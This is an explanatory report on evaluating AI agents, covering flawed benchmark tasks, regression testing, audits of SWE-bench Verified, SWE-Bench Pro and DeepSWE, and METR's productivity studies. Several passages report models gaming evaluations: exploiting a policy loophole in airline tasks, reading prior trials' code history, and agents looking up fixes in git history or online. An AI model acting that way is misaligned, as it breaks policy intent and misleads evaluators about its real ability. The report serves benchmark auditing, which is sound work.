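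Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* calls the upgrade an "insightful (and legitimate)" solution, but says that finding a way around a restriction could count as cheating in other contexts. Anthropic's system card for the model is more critical, describing a gap between the letter and the spirit of the instructions. The customer got the flights they wanted, at extra cost, but an airline that sells cheap tickets on the condition that nobody changes them might call this a failure. By Anthropic's own standard, the task was faulty because two experts could disagree about whether the model had passed. When Anthropic reworded the policy to rule out every way of making a change, the model stopped using the loopholes.

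The faults also distorted comparisons between models. On the original airline tasks, Opus 4.5 scored 70.1 percent and Sonnet 4.5 scored 70. After Anthropic corrected the loopholes and other errors, they scored 87.8 and 77.4. Anthropic has an interest in how its own models score, so it matters that outsiders also found faults. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page reports known problems in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in the original τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* reports that the benchmark's makers have since accepted fixes from Anthropic and from an audit by Amazon.

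A refund agent could find a similar loophole by giving a stranger store credit. A database check that covered only refunds would not detect the credit.

### How many trials, and when code is enough

Suppose the shop repairs its agent, but it still skips the identity check in one conversation in ten. The chance that five trials would all pass is 59 percent. The tester needs 29 trials for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure, so 30 would be reasonable after the first repair. Each trial should start from a clean copy of the system, because in some of its internal tests, Anthropic found Claude gaining an unfair advantage by reading the code history left by earlier trials.

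Thirty trials without a failure cannot rule out a rare one. Because the rule is simple, the shop should also make its refund software reject any payment without a confirmed code.

*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a way to test this kind of repair. The software records an agent's run, then replays the model's recorded decisions while actually running the new code. In one of the paper's six incidents, an agent refunded the wrong amount because it had based the amount on the order number. The replayed test checks that the repaired tool blocks the payment. It doesn't call a model, and the tests for all six incidents take 3.6 milliseconds in total, so developers can run them after every change.

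To see what the tests would catch, Chawla and Koul made 192 small changes to the repaired tools. The tests caught 51, and none of the changes they missed let the recorded unsafe action through. A test that replayed every step, including the tool's old response, caught none because the new code never ran. The evidence comes from six small incidents with simulated models, and the researchers wrote the incidents, repairs and checks together. A replay also can't show how the agent will behave after someone edits its system prompt, so the shop still needs the live trials.

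### From capability task to regression task

The refund pair starts in a capability suite, which contains tasks the agent often fails. The suite's pass rate should start low so that developers can see improvement. Once the agent passes the pair almost every time, developers move the tasks to the regression suite, where the pass rate should stay close to 100 percent and they should investigate any drop. The capability suite then needs harder tasks. The code-review company Qodo was initially unimpressed by Opus 4.5 because Qodo's tests allowed only one response and missed the model's gains on longer work.

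The *Behavioral Evaluations & EDK Guide* for Gemini CLI, Google's command-line programming agent, requires each new test to be labeled at first as one that usually passes. The test's author runs it at least three times, and it can be relabeled as one that always passes only after nightly runs show that it is stable. Three runs are too few to show this, because a test that fails one time in five will pass all three about half the time.

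Developers must then decide whether a failed test should block a change. Anthropic's course for software teams gives an example in which every test must pass, though it allows a lower threshold for suites of 20 to 50 tasks. Mullen and Gunderman advise against blocking a change because of one noisy run and prefer to track pass rates over many runs. With 50 tests that each pass 99 percent of the time, a harmless change has about a 40 percent chance of failing at least one. Blocking therefore suits tests that the agent passes practically every time, and the rest are better run in batches.

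Gemini CLI's developers had to make this choice in March 2026, when failed tests blocked all changes to the program. In *ci(evals): only run evals in CI if prompts or tools changed*, Gunderman (gundermanc, 2026) lifted the block, found a real regression behind the failures and fixed it. He then restored the requirement, but only for changes to prompts, tools or the tests themselves. This spares other developers delays, but a bug like the one that deleted Claude's reasoning could be outside the prompts and tools. The first chance to catch it would then be the nightly run, after the change had gone in.

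### Tests of a single action

Mullen and Gunderman observe that developers often can't tell why a benchmark's total score has moved by a few points. They recommend behavioral tests, each of which checks one observable action. In their example, an agent gets a question about the weather in Mountain View, California, and passes only if it searches the web. Other tests check whether the agent asks a question when a request is vague, or validates a build file after editing it. If the total score falls and the validation test starts failing, the developer has a likely cause to investigate.

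The weather test would pass an agent that searched and then made up a temperature, so it can't replace a check of the answer. Mullen and Gunderman also keep full benchmarks. They suggest letting a model rewrite its own system prompt until a failing test passes, while using the other tests to check that the new prompt hasn't broken anything else. Those tests should include a question like "who founded Apple?", which needs no search. Otherwise, the model could pass the weather test by adding an instruction to search for everything.

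Yadav's experiment gives evidence that an overall pass rate can hide a serious fault. Yadav planted seven defects, one at a time, in τ²-bench's airline agent. A defect counted as detected if the pass rate fell by more than 10 points and the drop was statistically significant. A suite of 50 handwritten tasks detected none, and a suite of 90 model-generated tasks detected only one, a forced handover to a human.

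Most of the defects affected too few tasks to be detected from the total score, and this could be calculated in advance. A defect can break only tasks that depend on the damaged part and that the agent passed before. If a suite of N tasks contains b such tasks, the defect can lower the total by at most b/N. In the handwritten suite of 50 tasks, the agent had passed three that required the tool for canceling reservations, so removing the tool could lower the total by at most 3/50, or 6 percentage points. All three failed once the tool was removed, but the total rose from 25 passes to 27 because results on other tasks happened to improve.

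On the seven tasks that involved cancellation, the pass rate was 43 points lower without the tool. Yadav chose this analysis after seeing the main results, and repeat runs reduced the drop to 14 points because two of the three original passes did not recur. But without the tool, the agent failed all 21 repeat trials. In a suite of 50 tasks, a refund task that always fails lowers the score by only two points, so the shop should check each regression test separately.

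Anthropic's course shows how such a test can help a developer find the cause of a failure. A programming agent at an insurance company has an instruction not to log full responses, which can contain personal data. Someone deletes the instruction to save space, believing another safeguard prevents the same problem. That safeguard only recognizes fields labeled as personal, and the agent logs a free-text field with a customer's name and phone number. One of the test's five checks fails, and the test prints the offending log entry, so the reviewer can see which instruction to restore.

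### The dispute over when to begin

Many companies have few tests to rerun when their agent changes. *AlphaEval* (2026) surveyed 27 companies with AI products and found that 63 percent had low confidence that model updates improved their product, and 26 percent had no explicit evaluation criteria. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found that 75 percent of the teams in its case studies had no benchmark set and relied on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring.

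Anthropic advises starting evaluations early, with 20 to 50 tasks drawn from real failures. Changes made early in an agent's development often have large effects, which a small set of tasks can detect. A team that waits has to work out what success means from a system already in use. Mullen and Gunderman instead advise relying on instinct and staff use first. They see no sense in evaluating a programming agent until it can handle routine work on its own code.

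The companies differ less in practice. Claude Code began with feedback from employees and users, and Anthropic added evaluations later. The team behind Bolt, an agent that builds apps, began testing after the product was already widely used, and it had a working evaluation system within three months.

Google's advice suits programming agents because the people who build them can use them all day. The shop's developers don't normally ask their own agent for refunds, and they are unlikely to try to steal from it. The case for early tests is much stronger for that agent, and the refusal task should exist before the first real customer arrives.

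In *Why it takes months to tell if new AI models are good*, the programmer Goedecke doubts that tests or first impressions can reveal a model's quality. Public tests cover a small part of programming, and companies have strong reasons to train for them. GPT-5 disappointed many people at its launch, but three months later he considered it very strong for agentic work. He judges a model by giving it problems he is already working on, which takes time because he has to do the work himself to assess the answers.

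This is a good objection to choosing a model by its published scores, but a weaker one to the refund test, which has a much narrower purpose. The shop might learn from months of real work which model serves its customers best, but before it releases a new prompt, it needs to know whether the agent still asks for the code.

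## SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro: two coding benchmarks withdrawn after audits

The shop's private refund test doesn't measure how different companies' models compare at other work, so people use public benchmarks for that. In programming, the usual one was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems that OpenAI published in August 2024. In February 2026, OpenAI advised developers to stop reporting scores on it and to use a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. In July, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro after judging about 30 percent of the benchmark's public tasks broken.

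### How the tests work

Each task comes from a bug report or feature request on GitHub that a programmer has already resolved by changing the project's code. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the model gets only the text of the report or request and the code as it stood before that change. It must write a patch, a set of edits to the code, without seeing the programmer's own patch.

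The model's patch must then pass every hidden test to solve the task. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix. Others already pass and should still pass after the change, so that a model can't fix one feature by breaking another.

This makes grading easy because nobody has to read the patch. But programmers wrote most of these tests to check one particular solution. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example from Pylint, a program that checks Python code. A user wanted Pylint's diagram tool to read programmers' notes about what type of data a variable holds. The programmer who added this wrote a function called "get_annotation". The tests load that function by name, but the task description never mentions it, so a model that solves the problem with a differently named function fails.

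The original SWE-bench, from 2023, had many faults of this kind. To make Verified, OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500. Verified scores became standard in announcements of new models. OpenAI also used the benchmark under its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks from its models, to track how well the models could program on their own. OpenAI argued in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* that it had to examine its evaluations carefully, because a bad one could make it underestimate or overestimate a model in an important risk category. Tests that reject correct patches lead to underestimates, which are the more dangerous mistake for a safety team.

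### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

In the six months to February 2026, the best score on Verified rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were limiting progress. It selected 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem the engineers reported.

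OpenAI concluded that at least 59.4 percent of the 138 tasks had serious faults. In 35.5 percent, as in the Pylint task, the tests required details that a correct solution doesn't need. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked features that the description didn't mention. For example, one task was based on a single change that fixed three reported bugs in a mathematical function. The task describes only one of the bugs, but the tests check all three.

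The 59.4 percent figure is the share of broken tasks among the 138 that OpenAI audited. It comes to 82 tasks, or 16 percent of the full benchmark of 500. The rate can't be applied to the other 362 tasks, since OpenAI chose the 138 because a model kept failing them, and tests that reject correct patches cause such failures.

If no model could pass those 82 tasks, the highest possible score would be 418 out of 500, about 84 percent. The best models had reached 80.9 percent, so they seemed to have nearly run out of tasks they could pass. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that broken tasks caused the slowdown. OpenAI described the faulty tasks as extremely difficult or impossible, and models can sometimes pass extremely difficult ones. The testing setup may also have held scores down. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the group made a major upgrade to its scaffold, computing environments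 and token limits eleven days before OpenAI's announcement, and performance improved significantly.

Later models scored well above 84 percent. By June, developers had reported 88.6 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 95.5 percent for Claude Mythos 5 (R&D World, 2026). At that score, Mythos 5 failed about 22 tasks. Even if all of them were among the 82 faulty tasks, it still passed about 60 tasks that OpenAI had judged extremely difficult or impossible to pass fairly.

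### Remembered fixes and weak tests

A model can pass an unfair test if the answer was in its training data. The projects in Verified are public and popular, so their code, release notes and bug fixes are likely to be in the training data of most large models. OpenAI first noticed the problem when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, required a parameter called "edit_only" that the task description didn't mention. GPT-5.2's visible reasoning included the fact that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. A programmer who knew Django well might have remembered that too, but a benchmark of programming skill shouldn't depend on knowing a project's release history.

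OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task in Verified. GPT-5 had the reference patch and 15 turns to find a prompt that would get the model to reproduce it. GPT-5.2 reproduced one fix exactly from a snippet of the task description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash recited a task's description and fix when given only the task's ID. For the worst cases, a separate judge model checked that GPT-5's questions had not given too much away.

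These examples leave little doubt that all three models had seen some of the answers. But OpenAI does not say how many of the 500 tasks each model could recall, or how much better the models did on those tasks. Its published evidence therefore does not fully support its conclusion that higher scores on Verified "no longer reflect meaningful improvements" in real programming ability.

Comparing a model's patches with the reference patches won't fill this gap. In November 2025, the original benchmark's website (SWE-bench, 2025) described a script that checks whether submissions contain the reference patch verbatim. The script can catch copying of a whole patch, but a model needs to remember only one function name to get past the obstacle in the Pylint task.

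Because OpenAI's audit began with tasks that a model often failed, it was also unlikely to find tests that are too easy to pass. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) looked for such tests in a sample of 49 tasks from Verified and found that 28.5 percent of the tasks had tests that an incorrect patch could pass in full. Across 134 sets of results developers had submitted, models scored about 14 points higher on these weakly tested tasks than on others people had rated equally difficult. Only about 14 tasks were weakly tested, so a different sample might give a much larger or smaller gap.

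### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers, designed SWE-Bench Pro to avoid several of these problems. Its tasks are longer than Verified's and not limited to Python. Of the 1,865 tasks, 731 are public. According to Scale AI's paper *SWE-Bench Pro*, the public tasks come only from projects with strong copyleft licenses, which require anyone who distributes modified code to share it on the same terms. Scale AI hoped these licenses would deter developers from training on the tasks. Experts also rewrote vague task descriptions instead of discarding the tasks.

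OpenAI recommended Pro because it seemed less contaminated. The questioning method that had found contamination in Verified turned up fewer and milder cases in Pro, and no model produced a complete reference patch. But OpenAI had not yet audited Pro's tests as it had audited Verified's. It published the results of an audit, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, only after the best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months.

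An automated filter first examined the task descriptions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious. OpenAI then reviewed these in two ways. In the first, Codex-based agents inspected each project's code, ran its tests and studied the failed attempts, and a researcher made the final decision. This found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4 percent of the benchmark. In the second, five software engineers examined each task and formed an opinion before seeing the filter's analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1 percent. The faults fell into four main categories.

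| Fault | What is wrong | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | They enforce details that the description doesn't specify | Correct patches fail |
| Underspecified description | It omits a requirement that nobody could reasonably infer | Correct patches fail |
| Misleading description | It contradicts the tests or suggests the wrong behavior | Patches that follow the instructions fail |
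| Low-coverage tests | They barely check the requested feature | Incomplete patches pass |

The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task where the instructions called for one space but the hidden test required two, so a model that followed the instructions would fail.

The estimate of 30 percent is less certain than it appears from the two similar counts, because both reviews covered only the flagged tasks. OpenAI does not report including any of the other 445 tasks. Including some would have shown how many broken tasks the filter missed and how often engineers looking for faults call an ordinary task broken.

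### Scoring 80 percent when 30 percent of the tasks are broken

If 30 percent of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken, the most an honest model could score is between 75 and 77 percent, not 70, because some of those tasks have low-coverage tests, which raise scores instead of lowering them. The engineers considered low coverage the main fault in 9.4 percent of Pro's tasks, and the review by agents put it at 4.1 percent. Excluding these leaves between 170 and 180 tasks in which correct work would fail.

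An audit by Datacurve, a company that builds training data for coding models, points to a similar limit. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* (2026) reports that Datacurve drew 30 tasks at random from Pro, had ten model configurations attempt each one three times, and asked a judge model whether each patch really solved the problem. Pro's tests had rejected 24 percent of the correct patches and accepted 8.5 percent of the wrong ones. If a model really solves a share s of the tasks, these rates imply that

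score = 0.76s + 0.085(1 − s)

A perfect model, with s equal to 1, would score 76 percent. Thirty tasks are too few to estimate that number precisely, and Datacurve had an incentive to find fault with SWE-Bench Pro because it was launching a competing benchmark.

Claude Mythos 5 still passed 587 tasks, or 80.3 percent. By OpenAI's counts, these must include at least 26 to 36 tasks whose tests should have rejected correct solutions. Some hidden requirements may have been predictable from the surrounding code, since programmers tend to follow a project's conventions for naming and structure. Some tasks may also have been fairer than the reviewers thought.

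A model may also have remembered the fix or looked it up. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit that had adopted Pro for its public dashboard of AI progress, found that agents looked up answers in its early runs. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains that a common setup restored a project's files to an earlier version but left the full change history on the machine. An agent with a command line could read the fix in that history or download the repaired code from the internet. CAIS hid the history and blocked access to GitHub, but warned that more powerful models might find other ways to game the test.

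None of this shows how much copying contributed to the score of 80.3 percent. But a model can get a respectable result without copying. With its protections in place, CAIS measured 56.7 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, slightly more than the 53.4 percent that Anthropic had reported. The scaffold made a bigger difference in some cases. OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 nano scored 37.4 percent with a plain command-line scaffold and 52.1 percent with Codex.

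The broken tasks can't account for all of the rise from 23.3 to 80.3 percent either. Even if models failed every broken task at the start and passed every one at the end, that would explain only 30 of the 57 points. The other 27 would have to come from tasks that nobody had judged broken. Unless the later models copied many of the answers to those tasks, they had become much better at this kind of programming.

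### DeepSWE

Datacurve released the benchmark DeepSWE in May 2026. It commissioned the 113 tasks instead of taking them from completed changes, so there is no existing fix for a model to remember or copy. Epoch AI notes that the tasks span 91 open-source projects and five programming languages, and that the hidden tests check what the code does, not how it is written. AI Engineer (2026), summarizing a talk by a Datacurve engineer, adds that most projects supply only one task, so familiarity with a few projects helps less than on Pro. In the audit that was unfavorable to Pro, DeepSWE's tests rejected only 1.1 percent of correct patches and accepted 0.3 percent of wrong ones.

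Five days after the release, Kim (2026) made a more basic check in *Auditing DeepSWE* by running each task's reference solution against that task's tests. All 113 failed on the first run because the testing setup lacked a piece of software. After Kim fixed that, four reference solutions still failed, even when rerun alone. The check took less than an hour and cost less than a dollar.

Kim could not tell whether those four tasks were broken from the start or broke later because outside software changed. In June Datacurve published a revision that removed unreliable tests and corrected problems caused by changes in outside software. It also grades each patch on a clean machine and deletes the record of later changes. According to Datacurve's *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026), the top models stayed in the same order and most scores moved by only a few points, though Gemini 3.5 Flash rose by nine.

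The programmer Dan Luu has a more fundamental objection, which is that a real difference on a benchmark may not matter for a user's own work. On DeepSWE, GPT-5.5 scored 67 percent and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 54 percent at the same effort setting, which did not match Luu's experience or that of people whose judgment Luu trusts. *Exercises in benchmarking and evals, part 7* counts 57 tasks on which GPT-5.5 did better, 22 on which Opus 4.8 did better, and 34 ties. If the models were equally good at these tasks, a split this lopsided would happen by chance less than once in a thousand tries. But Luu often uses coding agents in Rust, and only one of the Rust tasks even vaguely resembled Luu's work from the past year, so the difference gives Luu no reason to choose GPT-5.5.

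Anthropic makes a different complaint in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1. Its staff read transcripts of failed attempts and found patches that were as good as the reference solution, or more thorough, but failed because the tests fit only one solution. SWE-Bench Pro had the same fault. Anthropic gives no count, so this doesn't refute Datacurve's figure of 1.1 percent, though that figure came from a small sample and a judge model Datacurve chose.

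DeepSWE's protection against contamination will also weaken with time. Datacurve published the reference solutions that Kim ran, so later models may train on them. Fable 5.1 has a knowledge cutoff of June 2026, a month after DeepSWE's release. It scored 67.4 percent, below the older Fable 5's 69.9 percent, so there is no sign that it benefited.

### What developers report now

Developers no longer agree on a standard coding benchmark. In its September system card, Anthropic still reported 81.2 percent on Pro for Fable 5.1 but left out Verified. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from the same month, includes neither in its coding results. Both companies report results on DeepSWE, Terminal-Bench 4.0 and FrontierCode, which also grades the quality of the code.

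LLM Reference's *DeepSWE 1.1* collects the scores of other developers too.

| Model | DeepSWE v1.1 score | Tester | Scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Wonder Full | 79.0% | Meta | Not recorded |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 77.9% | Google | mini-swe-agent |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 75.5% | Moonshot | Claude Code |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 74.3% | Anthropic | Not named |
| GPT-6 Astra | 74.1% | Datacurve | mini-swe-agent |

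Ranking these models by their scores would be a mistake. The scores in the table span only 5 points, but with 113 tasks, a score near 75 percent has a margin of up to 8 points either way as an estimate of performance on similar tasks. The scaffolds also differ, and CAIS's results on Pro show that a scaffold alone can shift a score by more than 5 points.

FrontierCode scores are also hard to compare. The benchmark fails any patch that changes files outside the task, even when the change is useful. Anthropic found that an instruction to be brief reduced such changes, but the 63.6 percent it reported for Fable 5.1 was measured without that instruction. OpenAI reported 64.5 percent for GPT-6 Astra, which it had instructed to avoid unrelated cleanup, using wording similar to an instruction in Codex. It disclosed this in a footnote and said it had not tuned the instruction for the test. Astra's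 lead of 0.9 points means very little because only Astra was given such an instruction.

### OpenAI as developer, user and judge

OpenAI created Verified, used it to promote its models and inform its safety decisions, and then declared it unfit. OpenAI also had a commercial interest in which benchmark replaced it. In December 2025, two months before OpenAI recommended Pro, its GPT-5.2-Codex had the best score on Pro, 56.4 percent, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.2-Codex advances software engineering with better reasoning and context understanding* (2025). By the time OpenAI withdrew the recommendation, Mythos 5 led OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on Pro, 80.3 percent to 58.6 percent.

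The timing is a reason to check OpenAI's findings, but they hold up fairly well. The analytics firm Artificial Analysis had already removed Pro from its index of coding agents in June because some models had copied solutions. Datacurve had found Pro's tests unreliable before that, although it had an interest of its own. Anthropic has the opposite incentives, since it still reports Pro, on which it leads, and criticizes DeepSWE, on which Fable 5.1 trails OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These criticisms can all be correct, whatever the critics' motives. OpenAI could also have ranked the models on only the tasks that survived both reviews. If Anthropic's lead had disappeared, the broken tasks would have been distorting the comparison, and if it had remained, nobody could have suspected OpenAI of dropping the test to hide it.

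The benchmarks misled people to some extent before they were withdrawn. When Artificial Analysis replaced Pro with DeepSWE, Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points on its index and overtook Claude Code with Opus 4.8, at 73. Anyone who had chosen between the two by their rank on that index might have chosen differently a week later. The 27 points that broken tasks can't explain suggest that the broad trend was more trustworthy than the rankings. The research group METR has studied the separate question of whether a project's maintainers would accept the patches that pass.

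There is a lot of truth in the more favorable reading that the system worked, because the tasks, tests and reference patches were public and people could find the errors. Nobody could have discovered the Pylint fault from a score alone, and DeepSWE is open enough that Stanford AIMS Lab's *DeepSWE* offers 36,289 individual results for anyone to analyze. But the openness that exposed Verified's faults also let models learn its answers. After its first audit, OpenAI called for more privately written benchmarks, but outsiders would find it harder to notice if a test in a private benchmark required two spaces when the instructions said one.

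The favorable reading is only partly convincing, because the checks came so late. Verified had been in use for 18 months before OpenAI published its audit, and OpenAI recommended Pro to the whole field before auditing its tests. Publishing a benchmark makes an audit possible, but someone still has to do one before a company relies on the score. Audits are getting easier, as OpenAI points out, because models can now inspect tasks and tests in detail. A safety team could run every reference solution, as Kim did, then have engineers read a random sample of tasks, including ones that models pass. If OpenAI had done this in February 2026, it would probably have found that many of Pro's tests were no better than the Verified tests it was abandoning.

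## METR's two studies of programming: test scores, impressions and measured usefulness

A coding benchmark doesn't show how much work a model will save a programmer, even if none of its tasks are broken. Most people judge this from their own experience with a tool or from its published scores. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) has checked both against more direct measurements. In 2025 it timed experienced programmers working with and without AI, and found that they had misjudged how AI affected their speed. In 2026 it asked people who maintain well-known software projects whether they would accept AI-written patches that had passed a benchmark's tests, and they turned down more than half.

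### The 2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 programmers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and the programmers had worked on them for an average of five years.

The programmers listed 246 bugs to fix and features to add, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly decided, for each task, whether the programmer could use AI. The tasks took two hours on average, and METR paid the programmers $150 an hour. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models of early 2025.

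Some earlier studies counted lines of code or finished changes, but AI can raise both without getting more done, for instance by writing wordier code. METR avoided this distortion by fixing the tasks in advance. In its trial, programmers wrote 47 percent more lines per hour of expected work when they could use AI, so counting lines would have shown a large gain.

The table converts the forecasts and the result into the time a 100-minute task would take with AI allowed.

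| Source of the figure | Change in time | A 100-minute task takes |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | −39% | 61 minutes |
| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts | −38% | 62 minutes |
| Programmers' forecast before the work | −24% | 76 minutes |
| Programmers' estimate after the study | −20% | 80 minutes |
| Measured | +19% | 119 minutes |

The 95 percent range for the measured change runs from 2 to 39 percent more time. The trial is therefore only fair evidence that AI slowed these programmers down, but strong evidence that it did not save them 20 percent of their time. The simple averages differed by 34 percent. METR's figure is lower because it allows for the fact that the tasks on which AI was available happened to be somewhat longer, judging by the programmers' own estimates.

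The programmers predicted fairly well which tasks would take longer, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times, but they misjudged how AI affected their speed. That mistake is easy to make, because programmers do each task only once and have to guess how long it would have taken without AI. Some also found the work easier with AI and may have assumed it was faster too.

To look for causes of the slowdown, METR's researchers labeled 143 hours of screen recordings and examined 21 possible explanations. They found evidence for five, including the programmers' deep knowledge of their own code and the unreliability of the AI's suggestions. The programmers accepted fewer than 44 percent of those suggestions and spent 9 percent of their time checking and cleaning up the AI's output. Fewer than half had used Cursor before, but those who had were slower with AI by a similar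 amount. The sample was too small to establish how much any one cause mattered.

The programmers knew when they were using AI, and they reported their own working times, which is a weakness. But they believed AI was helping, so if that belief biased their reports, it would more likely have hidden a slowdown than created one.

METR cautioned that AI might still save a lot of time on new projects or unfamiliar code. In a later post on how it communicates its research, METR (2025) said an obvious concern was that people would overgeneralize from this result. AI tools have changed so much since the study that the 19 percent figure is not a sound basis for judging current ones.

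### Why the second trial gave an unreliable answer

METR began another trial in August 2025, in which 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. In February 2026, Becker, Rush and colleagues wrote in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the data were an unreliable signal of AI's current effect.

The returning programmers took 18 percent less time with AI (range: 38 percent less to 9 percent more), and those new to the study took 4 percent less (range: 15 percent less to 9 percent more). Some summaries get the direction wrong, perhaps because METR (2026) writes of "a speedup of -18%". METR measures the change in the time taken, so a minus sign means faster work. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes the estimate for the returning programmers as "essentially unchanged", although it had changed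 from a slowdown to a speed-up of about the same size.

The main problem was that many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some declined to take part. Between 30 and 50 percent of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would otherwise take 20.

Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that each take 100 minutes without AI, and AI saves 10 minutes on seven of them and 60 minutes on the other three. AI reduces the total time by 25 percent. If the programmer submits only those seven tasks, METR will measure a reduction of 10 percent, however carefully it randomizes.

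Random assignment gives a fair comparison only if programmers also finish the tasks they are assigned. Some were less likely to finish a task when they weren't allowed to use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If they gave up on the slow ones, working without AI would look faster than it was. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier about which tasks they submitted. Programmers who did other work while an agent was running found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

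METR concluded that AI was probably speeding programmers up more by early 2026 than a year before, but that its data were "very weak evidence" for the size of the increase. The first conclusion looks sound. METR based it partly on conversations with participants, the kind of evidence its first trial had undermined, but the measurements also support it. If the two estimates for the original group are treated as independent, a shift from 19 percent more time with AI to 18 percent less would happen by chance only about one time in 40. The missing tasks also probably made the speed-up look smaller than it was. Some of the shift could still be due to which programmers returned, since six of the original sixteen did not.

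The refusals themselves are harder to interpret. One participant compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. Walking is both slower and more tiring than riding, so participants may have refused to work without AI because it saves them time, effort or both.

### Comparing models when nobody will give up AI

A trial can avoid these refusals by giving everyone AI and varying the model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which each participant had eight hours of working time to make the same model-training script run faster. Participants were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. METR chose the task, so participants could not hold any back. But the result covers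 only one task and compares only the two models, so it doesn't show how much time either saves over working without AI.

Surveys are cheaper than trials, but the 2025 trial is a reason to distrust them. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers early that year, and their median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the medians were only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. Speed can increase more than value because people use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped, such as a dashboard the project hardly needs.

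METR's own employees reported smaller gains than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions about value. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

### Would a maintainer accept the patch?

A score can mislead users even when the tests are sound, because a patch that passes may still violate the project's conventions or break something the tests don't cover. In March 2026 METR published *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*. A pull request (PR) is a proposed change to a project's code, and merging it means accepting it. The study used tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark OpenAI had advised developers to stop using a month earlier.

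METR recruited four active maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts. Two work on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on pytest, projects that supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. They reviewed 296 patches by five models, the oldest being Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 original patches by human programmers, all of which the projects had accepted. METR did not tell the maintainers where any patch came from.

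The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of the human patches, which shows how strict and inconsistent the reviewing was. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 68 percent. If an acceptable patch has a 68 percent chance of being accepted, a model with 34 percent of its patches accepted is doing half as well as the human programmers, and its reported score is 50 percent. Test scores need no such correction, because the human patches all pass the tests.

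On this scale, the models' test scores averaged 24.2 points higher than their acceptance rates, with a standard error of 2.7. Roughly 56 percent of the models' attempts passed the tests, and the corrected acceptance rate was about 32 percent. Without the correction, the gap was 34.9 points.

The correction assumes that reviewers make mistakes in only one direction. Suppose they accept a share a of good patches and a share b of bad ones. If q is the true share of good patches, the share they accept overall is

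r = aq + b(1 − q)

so that

q = (r − b)/(a − b)

METR's correction in effect sets b to zero. With a at 0.68 and r at 0.34, this gives a q of 0.50. If maintainers accepted 10 percent of bad patches (b = 0.10), q would be 0.24/0.58, or 0.41, and METR's correction would overstate it.

The 68 percent comes from 47 patches, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 55 to 81 percent. METR's standard error doesn't account for this uncertainty, which alone would allow a gap of about 17 to 30 points. The maintainers may also have recognized some of the human patches, which would make the models look worse than they were. But these doubts are far too small to remove the gap. It would disappear only if the maintainers had accepted about 38 percent of the human patches, roughly the same share as for the AI patches that had passed the tests.

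### Why the maintainers said no

For each rejected patch, the maintainers gave a main reason. Some patches passed the tests but did not fix the reported problem, and some broke other code. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's standards. A patch that doesn't fix the problem is no use to anyone, but someone writing a script to use for a single afternoon may not care about style.

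METR also tried counting a patch as a success if the maintainer judged it more than 80 percent of the way to being acceptable. The models' scores were still only about half their test scores, so strictness about the finishing touches does not explain the gap.

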